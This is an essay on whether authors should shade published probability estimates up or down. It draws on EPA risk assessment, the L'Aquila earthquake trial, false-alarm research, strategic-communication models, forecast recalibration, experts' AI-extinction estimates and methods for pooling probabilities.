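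### A precaution that pays above 3.3%

Suppose a city can spend $1 million on a precaution that would prevent a $30 million loss. The precaution saves money on average if $30 million × p is more than $1 million, where p is the probability of the disaster, so p must be above 1/30, or about 3.3%. The table shows what happens if an author deliberately raises or lowers the estimate.

| Author's best estimate | Reported figure | Loss the city expects to prevent | Loss the author expects it to prevent | City's decision | Average cost of the wrong decision |
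|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Pay 1 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.5 | Don't pay | 0.5 |

In both cases the author has reversed the decision without the city's officials knowing. They think they have weighed the cost against the danger, but the author did it for them.

The author who reported 4% might object that the city's figure of 30 covers buildings but not deaths. If the true loss is 60, the threshold falls to about 1.7%, and an honest estimate of 2% is enough to justify the precaution. That is a good reason to raise the loss estimate, but not the probability. If the author argues for a higher loss openly, officials can reply that they have already counted the deaths, or that the money would save more lives in a hospital. Doubling the probability has the same effect on the calculation but hides the argument from officials, so they can't answer it.

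The city's problem also differs from that of the traveller, who estimates the queue in minutes and allows extra minutes because she dislikes being late. The city's ratio of 30 to 1 already reflects how much worse a disaster would be than a wasted precaution. If the author raises the probability for the same reason, the calculation counts that difference twice.

Raising an estimate from 2% to 4% changes the decisions only of readers whose threshold for acting lies between the two figures. Someone with a threshold of 1% would act anyway, and someone with a threshold of 10% would do nothing either way. If 2% is the best estimate, everyone whose decision changes does worse on average by their own values.

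This result assumes that readers use probabilities sensibly, and the best remaining argument for raising the stated probability is that they don't. Somebody who treats everything below 3% as impossible will ignore an unadjusted estimate of 2%, however large the loss. But another reader may be terrified by any mention of catastrophe, and a higher number would make that person's overreaction worse. An author who doesn't know how many readers of each kind there are can't know whether to raise or lower the number.

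Some decision-makers also want extra caution when the odds themselves are unknown, as with the blue and yellow marbles in Ellsberg's urn. Jeffrey discussed an extreme version, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is mildest. He objected that it treats nature as an opponent who knows what each person fears. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when. A decision-maker who wants this kind of caution needs to know the whole range. Reporting the top of the range as the best estimate makes the odds look better known than they are.

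Officials often add their own safety margin. Suppose the city doubles every estimate it receives, and the author's best estimate is 1%. If the author reports 1%, the city plans for 2%, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't pay. If the author has already doubled the figure, the city doubles it again to 4% and pays. Each meant to double the estimate, but together they quadrupled it, which is equivalent to treating the loss as 120. An article from the Cato Institute complained that US federal risk assessments "intermingle important policy judgments with science", and the Mercatus Center (2012) made a similar objection two decades later. Both organisations favour lighter regulation, but an official who wants stricter rules also needs to know how much caution a number already includes.

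### How small cautions multiply

The complaint was mainly about estimates of cancer risk. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made them. Analysts estimated how much of a chemical each factory released, how much of it people took in, and how much cancer each dose caused. At each step they tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk. For example, they might assume that factories ran at full capacity, or that somebody spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in animals along with malignant ones. When converting doses from mice to people, they scaled by body surface area rather than weight, which alone made the estimated risk about 13 times higher.

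Each choice may be reasonable, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles the expected value of each, the result is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk.

Caution compounds in a similar way when analysts choose a high percentile for each factor. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent lognormal factors, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, and that these curves all have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above the median on the logarithmic scale, so setting all three there puts the product 3 × 1.645σ, or 4.935σ, above its own median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √3 × σ, or 1.732σ. The cautious product is therefore 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. An analyst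 who allows a 5% chance of understating each factor ends up with only about a 0.2% chance of understating the risk.

Finkel answered the charge of compounding by arguing that a decision-maker who weighs both kinds of error equally needs the mean of the risk, which a few very high possibilities can pull far above the middle value. When a factor is extremely uncertain, its 95th percentile can be close to its mean or even below it, so multiplying several such percentiles would exaggerate the risk little or not at all. The next table shows whether this holds for the three lognormal factors. An uncertainty of "10 times" means that one standard deviation on either side of the middle value covers the range from a tenth of that value to ten times it.

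| Uncertainty in each factor | Each 95th percentile, compared with that factor's mean | Product of the three, compared with the mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times as high | 15 times as high |
| 5 times | 3.9 times as high | 58 times as high |
| 10 times | 3.1 times as high | 30 times as high |
| 25 times | 1.1 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 30 times | 0.8 times as high | 0.6 times as high |

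Finkel's reply works only when each factor is uncertain by about 25 times or more. Some steps in cancer estimates are that uncertain. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves report that the usual model for extrapolating from high doses to low ones often gives risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than its rivals. Many other steps are much less uncertain, and being cautious at each of those compounds into a large overestimate. Caution also compounds in arguments like Carlsmith's, where a premise put at 40% can't be ten times too low because no probability can exceed 100%. Adding ten percentage points to each of his first five premises more than doubled his estimate.

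Nichols and Zeckhauser's most damaging objection was that agencies exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose one chemical causes an expected ten deaths a year and another causes three. If analysts double the first estimate and multiply the second by 32, officials will see 20 deaths for the first chemical and 96 for the second. They may then spend their limited money on the less dangerous chemical, and more people will die than if the analysts had not been cautious at all. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, in *Resources*, also considered this a better argument against cautious estimates than the claim that they make the public too afraid, since some "worst cases" are much less plausible than others.

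Besides his arithmetic, Finkel argued that the public and Congress had repeatedly asked for protection against uncertain dangers, and that the Clean Air Act required "an ample margin of safety". In his view, using a best estimate was also a value judgement, because it treats unnecessary deaths and unnecessary spending as equally bad mistakes. He thought undiscovered factors were more likely to increase a risk than to reduce it, though he admitted that either could happen. The committee behind the 1994 report did not reach a consensus to endorse his principle. It printed his appendix alongside another that favoured making the fullest use of scientific information. Finkel later became director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, and in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* he again disputed the charge that risk experts were overcautious.

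Finkel was right that a society may choose to be cautious, but this doesn't settle whether the caution belongs in the estimate or in the decision. The EPA's guidelines described its figures as a "plausible upper bound", which is a kind of planning value rather than a best estimate. Even so, Nichols and Zeckhauser found that analysts rarely told the agency's leaders the most likely value or the range, and that few people realised how many upward adjustments a figure contained. Officials could tell from the label that the number was high, but without a best estimate they couldn't tell whether it was high by a factor of two or a thousand.

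### False reassurance in L'Aquila

According to the National Academies, many risk analysts believe that a false assurance of safety is far worse than a false alarm. People now most often cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as an example.

Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months, and a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large one from radon measurements. The national civil protection department wanted to calm people, and on 31 March it brought scientific advisers to the city for a meeting. In a television interview beforehand, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could go and have a glass of wine. In fact, a series of small earthquakes slightly raises the chance of a large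 one. According to the minutes of the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Relatives had testified that their families used to go outside after strong tremors but stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. De Bernardinis's remaining conviction was for reassuring people, although newspapers often reported the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

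The courts accepted that the reassurance contributed to some of the deaths, though nobody can know who would have slept outside without it. A higher official probability probably wouldn't have justified evacuating the city either. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, combined earthquake probabilities with costs and found that such evacuations are rarely worth the cost.

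A family could take a much easier precaution by sleeping in the car. Suppose they think dying in a collapsed house is 100,000 times as bad as a cold night in the car. Sleeping outside is then worthwhile if the chance of a fatal collapse that night is above 0.001%. A city could rightly refuse to evacuate at a probability high enough that some families should sleep outside, especially those in old stone houses. Saying "a large earthquake is unlikely, but more likely than usual" would have let both decide sensibly and avoided the mistake in L'Aquila without exaggerating the danger.

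### False alarms, fear and panic

Raising a probability will cause more unnecessary precautions, and researchers disagree about how much these weaken people's response to later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. It estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they took shelter. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in one summer had prompted evacuation warnings there and then struck North Carolina. The first false alarm had little effect on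 whether people left for the second hurricane.

The tornado study counts deaths, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect how many people die. The surveys measure individual responses, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Together they give some reason to think that false alarms can lead to deaths, but little reason to think that a few will make everyone ignore warnings.

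A precaution that turns out to be unnecessary doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If the city with the 3.3% threshold takes precautions each time a well-calibrated forecast gives a 4% chance of disaster, no disaster will follow about 24 times out of 25. Residents may feel that the officials were wrong those 24 times, but they have less reason to if the officials told them "4%" and not just "take precautions."

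LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested something similar in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, and lost much more if the roads froze untreated. A computer advised them, sometimes with false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of freezing, participants followed it more often and made better decisions. In this experiment, giving an honest probability improved the response to warnings, which is what authors who shade their estimates up hope to achieve.

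Writers who state a lower probability than they believe often say they want to avoid panic, but the evidence for that danger is weak. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed decades of disaster research and concluded that people seldom panic, even in fires and collapsing buildings, and are more likely to help each other. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. The effect was larger when a message also told people what they could do. But most of the messages were about personal health, where people can usually do something about the risk, so the results may not carry over to a catastrophe that most readers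 can't do anything about.

### When a labelled planning value is enough

The author who believes the probability is 2% could write to the city: "My best estimate is 2%. I suggest planning as if it were 4%, because your figure for the loss leaves out deaths." The officials can then accept the margin, reject it or notice that they have already added one. They can also use the best estimates to compare this risk with others. A planning value works well here because the author knows who will use it and for what decision, and gives the best estimate beside it.

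Authors should also add the margin last. An author with six premises should give an honest probability for each, multiply them, and then add any margin to the result. Otherwise nobody, including the author, will know how large the total margin is. The EPA's upper bounds had this problem even though they were labeled.

A single planning value usually won't suit everyone in a general audience, for the same reason that Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian needed different standards. Journalists may also drop the label, so if an author leads with a planning value of 4%, readers may remember it as the estimate. It is safer to put the best estimate first and give the advice in words, matched to how burdensome each precaution is. In L'Aquila, officials could have said that a large earthquake remained unlikely and that they would not evacuate the city, but that anyone in a weak building who felt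 a strong tremor should sleep elsewhere that night.

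## Can an author correct for other people's bias?

Authors also adjust their estimates because they distrust other people's. Bensinger suspected that writers on AI risk chose low figures to look respectable, and critics have accused climate scientists of avoiding dramatic claims. An author who believes such a charge might publish a higher figure to compensate. This is easily confused with two more defensible ways of dealing with bias.

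An author can correct her own belief. Suppose she puts a risk at 15%, then notices that she has read only pessimists. She reads some optimists and settles on 10%. Reporting 10% is honest, since she now believes it, but this kind of correction isn't always reliable. When she finds a bias, she knows which way to move but seldom how far, and she may stop looking for biases once she likes the number.

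An author can also recalibrate a set of estimates, or adjust them statistically for a bias found in past results. If it rained on only 5% of the days when a forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain, she can treat that forecaster's next 20% as 5%. This is honest if she says whose estimates she changed and how, and it is as reliable as the record she based the change on.

An author who believes the probability is 10% might publish 20% to offset other people's bias, because she thinks other experts have halved their figures or expects readers to halve hers. Readers will take the 20% as her belief, so she is overstating her estimate, even if she is right about the other experts.

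### One report and three readers

An author who believes 10% but states 20% conveys her actual estimate only to readers who halve the figure. Readers who take it at face value will think the catastrophe is twice as likely as she does.

| Reader | Belief after a report of 20% | Belief after a report of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the author | 20% | 10% |
| Halves the figures of alarmed authors | 10% | 5% |
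| Doubles every figure, assuming that all experts understate | 40% | 20% |

If the author believes 10% but reports 20%, only the sceptic, who halves the figure, ends up with the right number. The trusting reader believes 20%, and the reader who doubles everything believes 40%, because that reader and the author have both corrected for the same timidity. Honestly reporting 10% also misleads two of the three readers, but the author can reduce those errors by writing that 10% is her best estimate and that she has not adjusted it for anyone's reaction. If she explained that she had inflated her estimate to 20%, she would lose the effect she wanted.

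An author who wants to offset the figures that readers have already seen has to distort her own even more. Suppose she and four other experts each believe 10%, but the other four publish 5%, and a reader averages all five published figures. If she publishes 10%, the average is only 6%. To raise it to 10%, she would have to publish 30%, and a reader who sees one 30% among four 5%s may discard it. She would do better to publish 10% and explain why she thinks the others halved theirs. Readers who find her reasons convincing can then double the other four figures.

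### What models of strategic communication predict

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, with one author and one reader. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the author knows a number the reader needs for a decision, and wants the reader to act as if it were higher. The author faces no penalty for lying, and the reader can't check the message but knows the author's motive.

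Suppose the reader considers every author's estimate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and the author wants the reader to believe a number 10 points above the actual estimate. If the reader believed exact numbers, an author with an estimate of 20% would say 30%, so the reader can't trust exact numbers. The author can convey only whether the estimate is below or above 30%. A reader told "low" assumes 15%, the middle of the lower range, and a reader told "high" assumes 65%, the middle of the upper range. The cutoff is 30% because an author with that estimate wants the reader to believe 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the author wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the reader can't learn anything about the estimate from any message.

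An author usually has some reason not to lie, such as the risk of getting caught, the work of faking evidence, or a simple dislike of lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled these as a penalty that grows faster as the lie gets bigger, and found that authors then almost always claim more than the truth. The reader expects this and discounts the claim, so the exaggeration doesn't systematically deceive anyone. But an author who told the truth would be worse off, because the reader would discount that too.

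A simplified case, which ignores the limits at 0% and 100%, shows why the author is stuck. She believes the probability is 10% and wants the reader to believe it is 20%. She dislikes misstating her own belief as much as she dislikes the reader's belief missing her target by the same number of percentage points, and each dislike is measured by the square of that number. The reader subtracts 10 points from whatever she reports.

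| Report | Reader's belief | Cost of missing the target | Cost of lying | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 20% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 30% | 20% | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Her best choice is to report 20%. The reader then believes 10%, which is correct, and so has no reason to stop subtracting. If she had told the truth and the reader had trusted her, the reader would also have believed 10%, and her total loss would have been only 100. The lie persuades nobody and increases her loss, but as long as the reader expects a lie, honesty would increase her loss even more.

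Probabilities can't exceed 100%, and in Kartik's model the authors with the highest estimates all make the highest claims, so readers can't tell them apart. An author who believes the probability is 10% and doubles her report each time readers learn to halve it again would report 20%, then 40%, then 80%, and couldn't double it after that.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. Kartik cites studies showing that stock analysts give inflated recommendations for their firms' underwriting clients. In a laboratory experiment, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people send free messages or throw away money to make their messages more credible. A model based on Kartik's, with a cost of lying, fitted their behaviour best.

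In the theory, readers can correct for exaggeration only if they know which way the author wants to exaggerate and how strongly. Readers of AI risk estimates don't know this. Some suspect researchers of hype, and others suspect them of holding back. Some readers also take public estimates at face value, and an inflated number misleads them even if everyone else discounts it. So the models give good reason to expect that exaggeration will spread once it starts, but not that the public will correct for it.

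### Correcting the weather forecast

Recalibration works best when forecasters have a long record. The Weather Channel tended to overstate low chances of rain, a habit known as a "wet bias". When it forecast a 20% chance, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim analyzed 169,163 forecasts and concluded that users should adjust those of 30% or less, sometimes by a lot, but could take same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% at face value.

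Even with this much data, a crude correction fails. The channel's same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, and rain followed 18.0% of the time, so a reader might cut every forecast by about 22%. That would lower a 20% forecast to about 16%, still almost three times the observed frequency of rain, and a 60% forecast, which was about right, to 47%. The bias also changed with the season, averaging 2.9 points in the cooler half of the year and 8.6 in the warmer half. It also varied with how far ahead the forecast was made. Forecasts seven days ahead were slightly too low on average, while those eight days ahead were 5.2 points too high.

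Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later examined almost 13 million rain forecasts from three providers. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to compare them with, and waiting won't help much. Suppose a reader thinks an expert's 5% and a higher figure of 20% are equally likely to be correct. If the period ends without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the 5% should rise only from 50% to 54%, since survival was likely under either figure. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to do the calculation. Experts' records on shorter-range questions help somewhat, but their bias may differ at longer ranges, as the Weather Channel's did between its seven-day and eight-day forecasts.

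No comparable evidence supports the claim that AI experts halve their figures. Comparing private and public figures, as suggested above for climate scientists, would help here too, and a few people have described what they hear in private. The online post *n=3 AI Risk Quick Math and Reasoning* describes conversations that its writer had mostly kept private to avoid being alarmist. Even there, well-informed people gave figures from almost 0% to over 80%. Doubling an estimate of 80% would give an impossible 160%. The writer also asked two friends about the chance that humanity would be extinct, or nearly so, within 50 years. Both first called it "not very likely", or something similar, and then gave 10% and 15%. The words alone might have reassured a listener who would have found those numbers alarming.

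Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a stronger accusation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully in the media to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, some of the people best placed to judge the risk are understating their worry. But he gave no public and private estimates to compare, so nobody can work out how far to adjust. Experts who say nothing also lower the average of the published estimates if they are more worried than those who speak, even though they have not misstated a figure.

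### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave two different estimates of the existential threat from AI in 2024. He said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He put it at 10% to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. He also described himself as slightly depressive. He thought 50% was a good number because nobody had a clue, but he moderated it because other people thought they had some clue.

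Whether this was shading down depends on what he believed after listening to the others. If Hinton would now regard 10 to 20 cents as a fair price for the ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens, then 10% to 20% is a peer-adjusted estimate and his real belief, and the 50% is what he would think if he ignored his colleagues. If he would still value the ticket at more than 50 cents, he was shading down. It seems more likely that he was describing a peer adjustment in loose language, although his "I don't say that" sounds like shading. The reason he gave, that other informed people disagree, is a reason to change one's mind, and allowing for a gloomy temperament is a way of correcting one's own belief. He also gave both figures openly. The size of the adjustment is plausible too, since someone who starts at 50% and gives three quarters of the weight to colleagues averaging 5% ends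 up at about 16%.

His later statements make the number harder to interpret. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable and that 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate. In October he repeated the 10% to 20% to *The Guardian*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen, as the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026) reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison works well, but it would also work at 3% or 50%. If he chose the figure mainly to show that the risk is serious, readers shouldn't treat it as a careful measure of his belief. Some will also see it as campaigning, since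 he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Readers often see only one of his two figures. The If Anyone Builds It web page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes "more than 50 percent" and leaves out his lower range of 10% to 20%. The headline of the 字母榜 article gives only the lower range.

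### Counting the same opinions twice

An expert can sensibly move towards colleagues' views, but this distorts the result when readers then combine the published figures. Suppose five experts think about a risk independently. One arrives at 50% and the other four at 5%, for an average of 14%. The first expert hears the others' views and adopts and publishes the average, while the others publish their original 5%. A reader who averages the five published figures gets 6.8% instead of 14%.

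That reader has counted the four low opinions twice, once directly and once inside the 14%. The first expert's own judgement now has only 4% of the weight, and each of the others has 24%. If the first expert adopts the new average too, the next average is 5.4%, down from 14%, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

If all five experts adopted the original average, the reader would see five estimates of 14%. This would look like strong agreement, even though no expert had reached that figure alone and their original estimates differed by a factor of ten.

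Experts can prevent both mistakes by publishing two numbers, for example: "On my own I would say 50%. Having heard my colleagues, I believe 14%." A reader collecting opinions should use the 50%, and a reader who wants to know what this expert believes should use the 14%. Hinton came close to doing this in 2024, but few people who quote him give both numbers.

### Who becomes an AI safety researcher?

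An average can mislead even if everyone gives an honest, independent estimate, because the people in the sample may not be typical. Carlsmith raised this worry about AI safety researchers. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 900 put the risk at 2% while 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the less worried group and half of the more worried group go into AI safety, the field will have 9 people at 2% and 50 people at 30%. Its average will be about 26%, compared with 4.8% for everyone who studied the arguments.

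Selection shows only that the field's average doesn't represent everyone who considered the question. It doesn't justify dividing the field's estimates by five. The 50 researchers may be more worried because they understand the problem better, and most of the 900 may have spent only an afternoon on it.

Selection can also make a group underestimate a risk. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work for a company that builds it, or may leave, as Coxon did. If enough people do, the average estimate inside the company will fall even though nobody there has become more optimistic.

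Surveying a wider group avoids part of the problem. If Anyone Builds It cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two academic AI conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Not all of them had chosen their careers because they feared AI, though worried people may have been more willing to answer. The page's list of expert opinions is much less representative. It lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at about 20%, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo at 70% and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%. Everyone on the list had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The list omits Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks the risk is close to zero.

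### The case for candour

If experts have been understating their worries, the simplest remedy is for them to state those worries in full. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who fear extinction often talk about milder dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect those to be better received. He thinks they mistake their own discomfort for evidence of how the audience will react. At one dinner with an elected official, the boldest worry the other guests were willing to raise was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that this could start in as little as three years.

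Soares also cited the response to his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that most of the AI workers and elected officials they approached had declined to comment. The praise suggests that some people will listen to blunt warnings, but someone can recommend a book without agreeing with its authors' probability of catastrophe.

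Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had not understood its purpose, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto fit both explanations.

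Several readers objected. One argued that a tougher bill would have been even less likely to pass, and that attitudes in Washington had changed mainly because AI had become more capable. The same reader warned that presenting a disputed belief as obvious may make listeners feel the speaker thinks they are stupid. Another pointed out that people have learned to ignore anyone who says a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention because the stakes are huge. Soares replied that few people who have studied the issue think the chance is tiny, and that those who believe it is substantial do damage by talking as if it were tiny.

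The sharpest disagreement was over what a moderate estimate allows someone to say. Soares thought experts get lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25% or above 90%, and forget to tell politicians that the race is reckless and should stop. A commenter who put the risk at 25% replied that he couldn't honestly say this without specifying how it should stop, since some ways of stopping might make things much worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists demanding an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. He had a point, because someone who puts the risk at 25% but uses the slogans of someone who puts it at 90% may give the impression of a much higher estimate, and so overstate the risk without stating a number.

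Vague but candid language can cause a similar problem. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He was plainly worried, but readers couldn't tell what probability he meant.

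Huang objected to such warnings altogether. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that predictions of doom "are hurtful". His company sells the chips that AI developers need, so he has a financial reason to want fewer warnings. But a high estimate could do harm if it were wrong. That risk is a reason to check the estimate more carefully rather than lower it, as it is when other stakes are high.

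Soares's argument doesn't support offsetting either. He asks whether speakers have plainly described the situation as they see it, which he distinguishes from causing as much concern as they can. An author who believes the probability is 10% also doesn't need to claim 20% to justify alarm. If Anyone Builds It argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

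One reader who disagreed with Soares about much else accepted his advice to speak without shame, but added that people can follow it without sharing his belief. They could say just as firmly that the danger is real and that society should do more about it. People who have studied the arguments and put the risk at 1% should speak plainly too. If only the most worried experts become more candid, the public will hear more honest estimates but may get a less accurate idea of what experts as a whole believe.

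## Which single number best represents a wide range?

Even an author who wants only to be candid has to reduce several defensible values to one. Honest rules for doing this can give results that differ severalfold.

Take the author with three models again, who gives 45% weight to a probability of 1%, 35% to 5% and 20% to 30%.

| Rule | How it works here | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Most trusted model | Take the value with the largest weight | 1% |
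| Geometric mean of odds | Average the logarithms of the odds, then convert back | 3.7% |
| Median | Add up the weights from the lowest value until they reach 50% | 5% |
| Mean | 0.45 × 1% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% | 8.2% |
| Midpoint of the range | Halfway between 1% and 30% | 15.5% |
| Highest value | Take the top of the range | 30% |

In general, if the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and their weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, the mean is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃. The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds instead. The odds of an event, o, are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, or p/(1 − p), so a 30% chance has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The logarithm of the pooled odds is w₁ ln o₁ + w₂ ln o₂ + w₃ ln o₃. Here it is −3.27, so the pooled odds are 0.038 and the pooled probability, o/(1 + o), is 3.7%.

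The rule uses odds because the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves gives inconsistent answers. It would put the catastrophe at 3.5% and its absence at 91.0%, which add up to only 94.5%. With odds, the two figures are 3.7% and 96.3%, which add up to 100%.

### Why the mean is the right number for a decision

If the weights are the author's real credences, the probability of the catastrophe is the mean, 8.2%. This follows from the law of total probability, by which an event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis.

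Among 1,000 cities in this author's position, the 1% model would be correct in 450, which would suffer 4.5 disasters on average. The 5% model would be correct in 350 cities, with 17.5 disasters, and the 30% model in 200, with 60. The total is 82 disasters, or a probability of 8.2% per city. Someone who sold a ticket in each city for 3.7 cents, paying a dollar if disaster struck there, would lose 4.5 cents per ticket on average.

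The choice of rule can also change a city's decision. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent a $30 million loss, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 6.7%. A city that relied on the most trusted model, the geometric mean or the median would not buy it. But if all 1,000 cities made that choice, they would lose $2,460 million to disasters, while the precautions would have cost $2,000 million.

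Of the 82 disasters, 60 come from the model the author trusts least, so the mean depends heavily on a weight that may be little more than a guess. If the author moved half of that model's weight to the 1% model, the mean would fall from 8.2% to 5.3%, and the precaution would no longer be worth buying. The median would also fall, from 5% to 1%, because the 1% model would then have more than half the weight. With the original weights, though, if the highest model gave 90% instead of 30%, the mean would rise to 20.2% while the median would stay at 5%. An author who believes there is a 20% chance that the extreme value is correct shouldn't ignore it, even though people often praise the median for ignoring extreme values.

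### Pooling different people's opinions

The three models are rival hypotheses, and the author weights each by how likely it is to be correct. Other people's opinions often aren't rival hypotheses, because they can rest on separate evidence. Suppose two geologists start from even odds on whether a slope will collapse. Each then studies separate evidence and arrives at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If their evidence is independent, someone who has both sets should multiply the odds to get 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. Any average of their estimates would still be 10%, which would be right if both geologists had read the same report.

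No averaging rule can be correct in all such cases, but supporters of the geometric mean of odds like that it gives the same result whether experts' estimates are pooled before or after they update on the same evidence. Suppose one expert puts a catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and then both see a warning sign that has a 90% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each expert should multiply their odds by nine, and pooling with the geometric mean gives about 47% in either order. With a simple mean, the order matters. Averaging first gives 25.5%, which the sign raises to about 75%. Updating first gives 8% and 90%, which average 49%.

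The discrepancy arises only because the simple mean keeps the weights equal after the warning sign appears. If the weights are credences about which expert is right, the sign should change them too. The expert who said 50% expected the sign more than the other did, so that expert's weight rises from 50% to 82%, and the weighted mean is then about 75% in either order.

A single extreme estimate can also pull the geometric mean of odds far from the other estimates. If four experts say 10% and a fifth says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 8% and the median is 10%, but the geometric mean of odds gives a probability below 0.3%. If the fifth expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other four estimates.

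The researcher Jaime Sevilla generally favours the geometric mean of odds, and recommends it for combining probabilities from people who have each considered everything they know. He says it did better than the mean and the median in two large tests on past forecasts. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommends the mean of the probabilities. Using a different rule for each case seems sensible, though we can't tell from tests on ordinary forecasts which rule works best for human extinction.

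### How *Dissolving AI Risk* reached 1.6%

*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, shows how much the choice of number can matter. It was an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The Fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI arrived, and had said that an estimate as low as 3% would drastically change its strategy. The essay's headline estimate was about 1.6%.

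In one survey, 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that advanced AI arrives. Of these readers, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. A computer then picked one person's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, but around one in twenty was 50% or higher.

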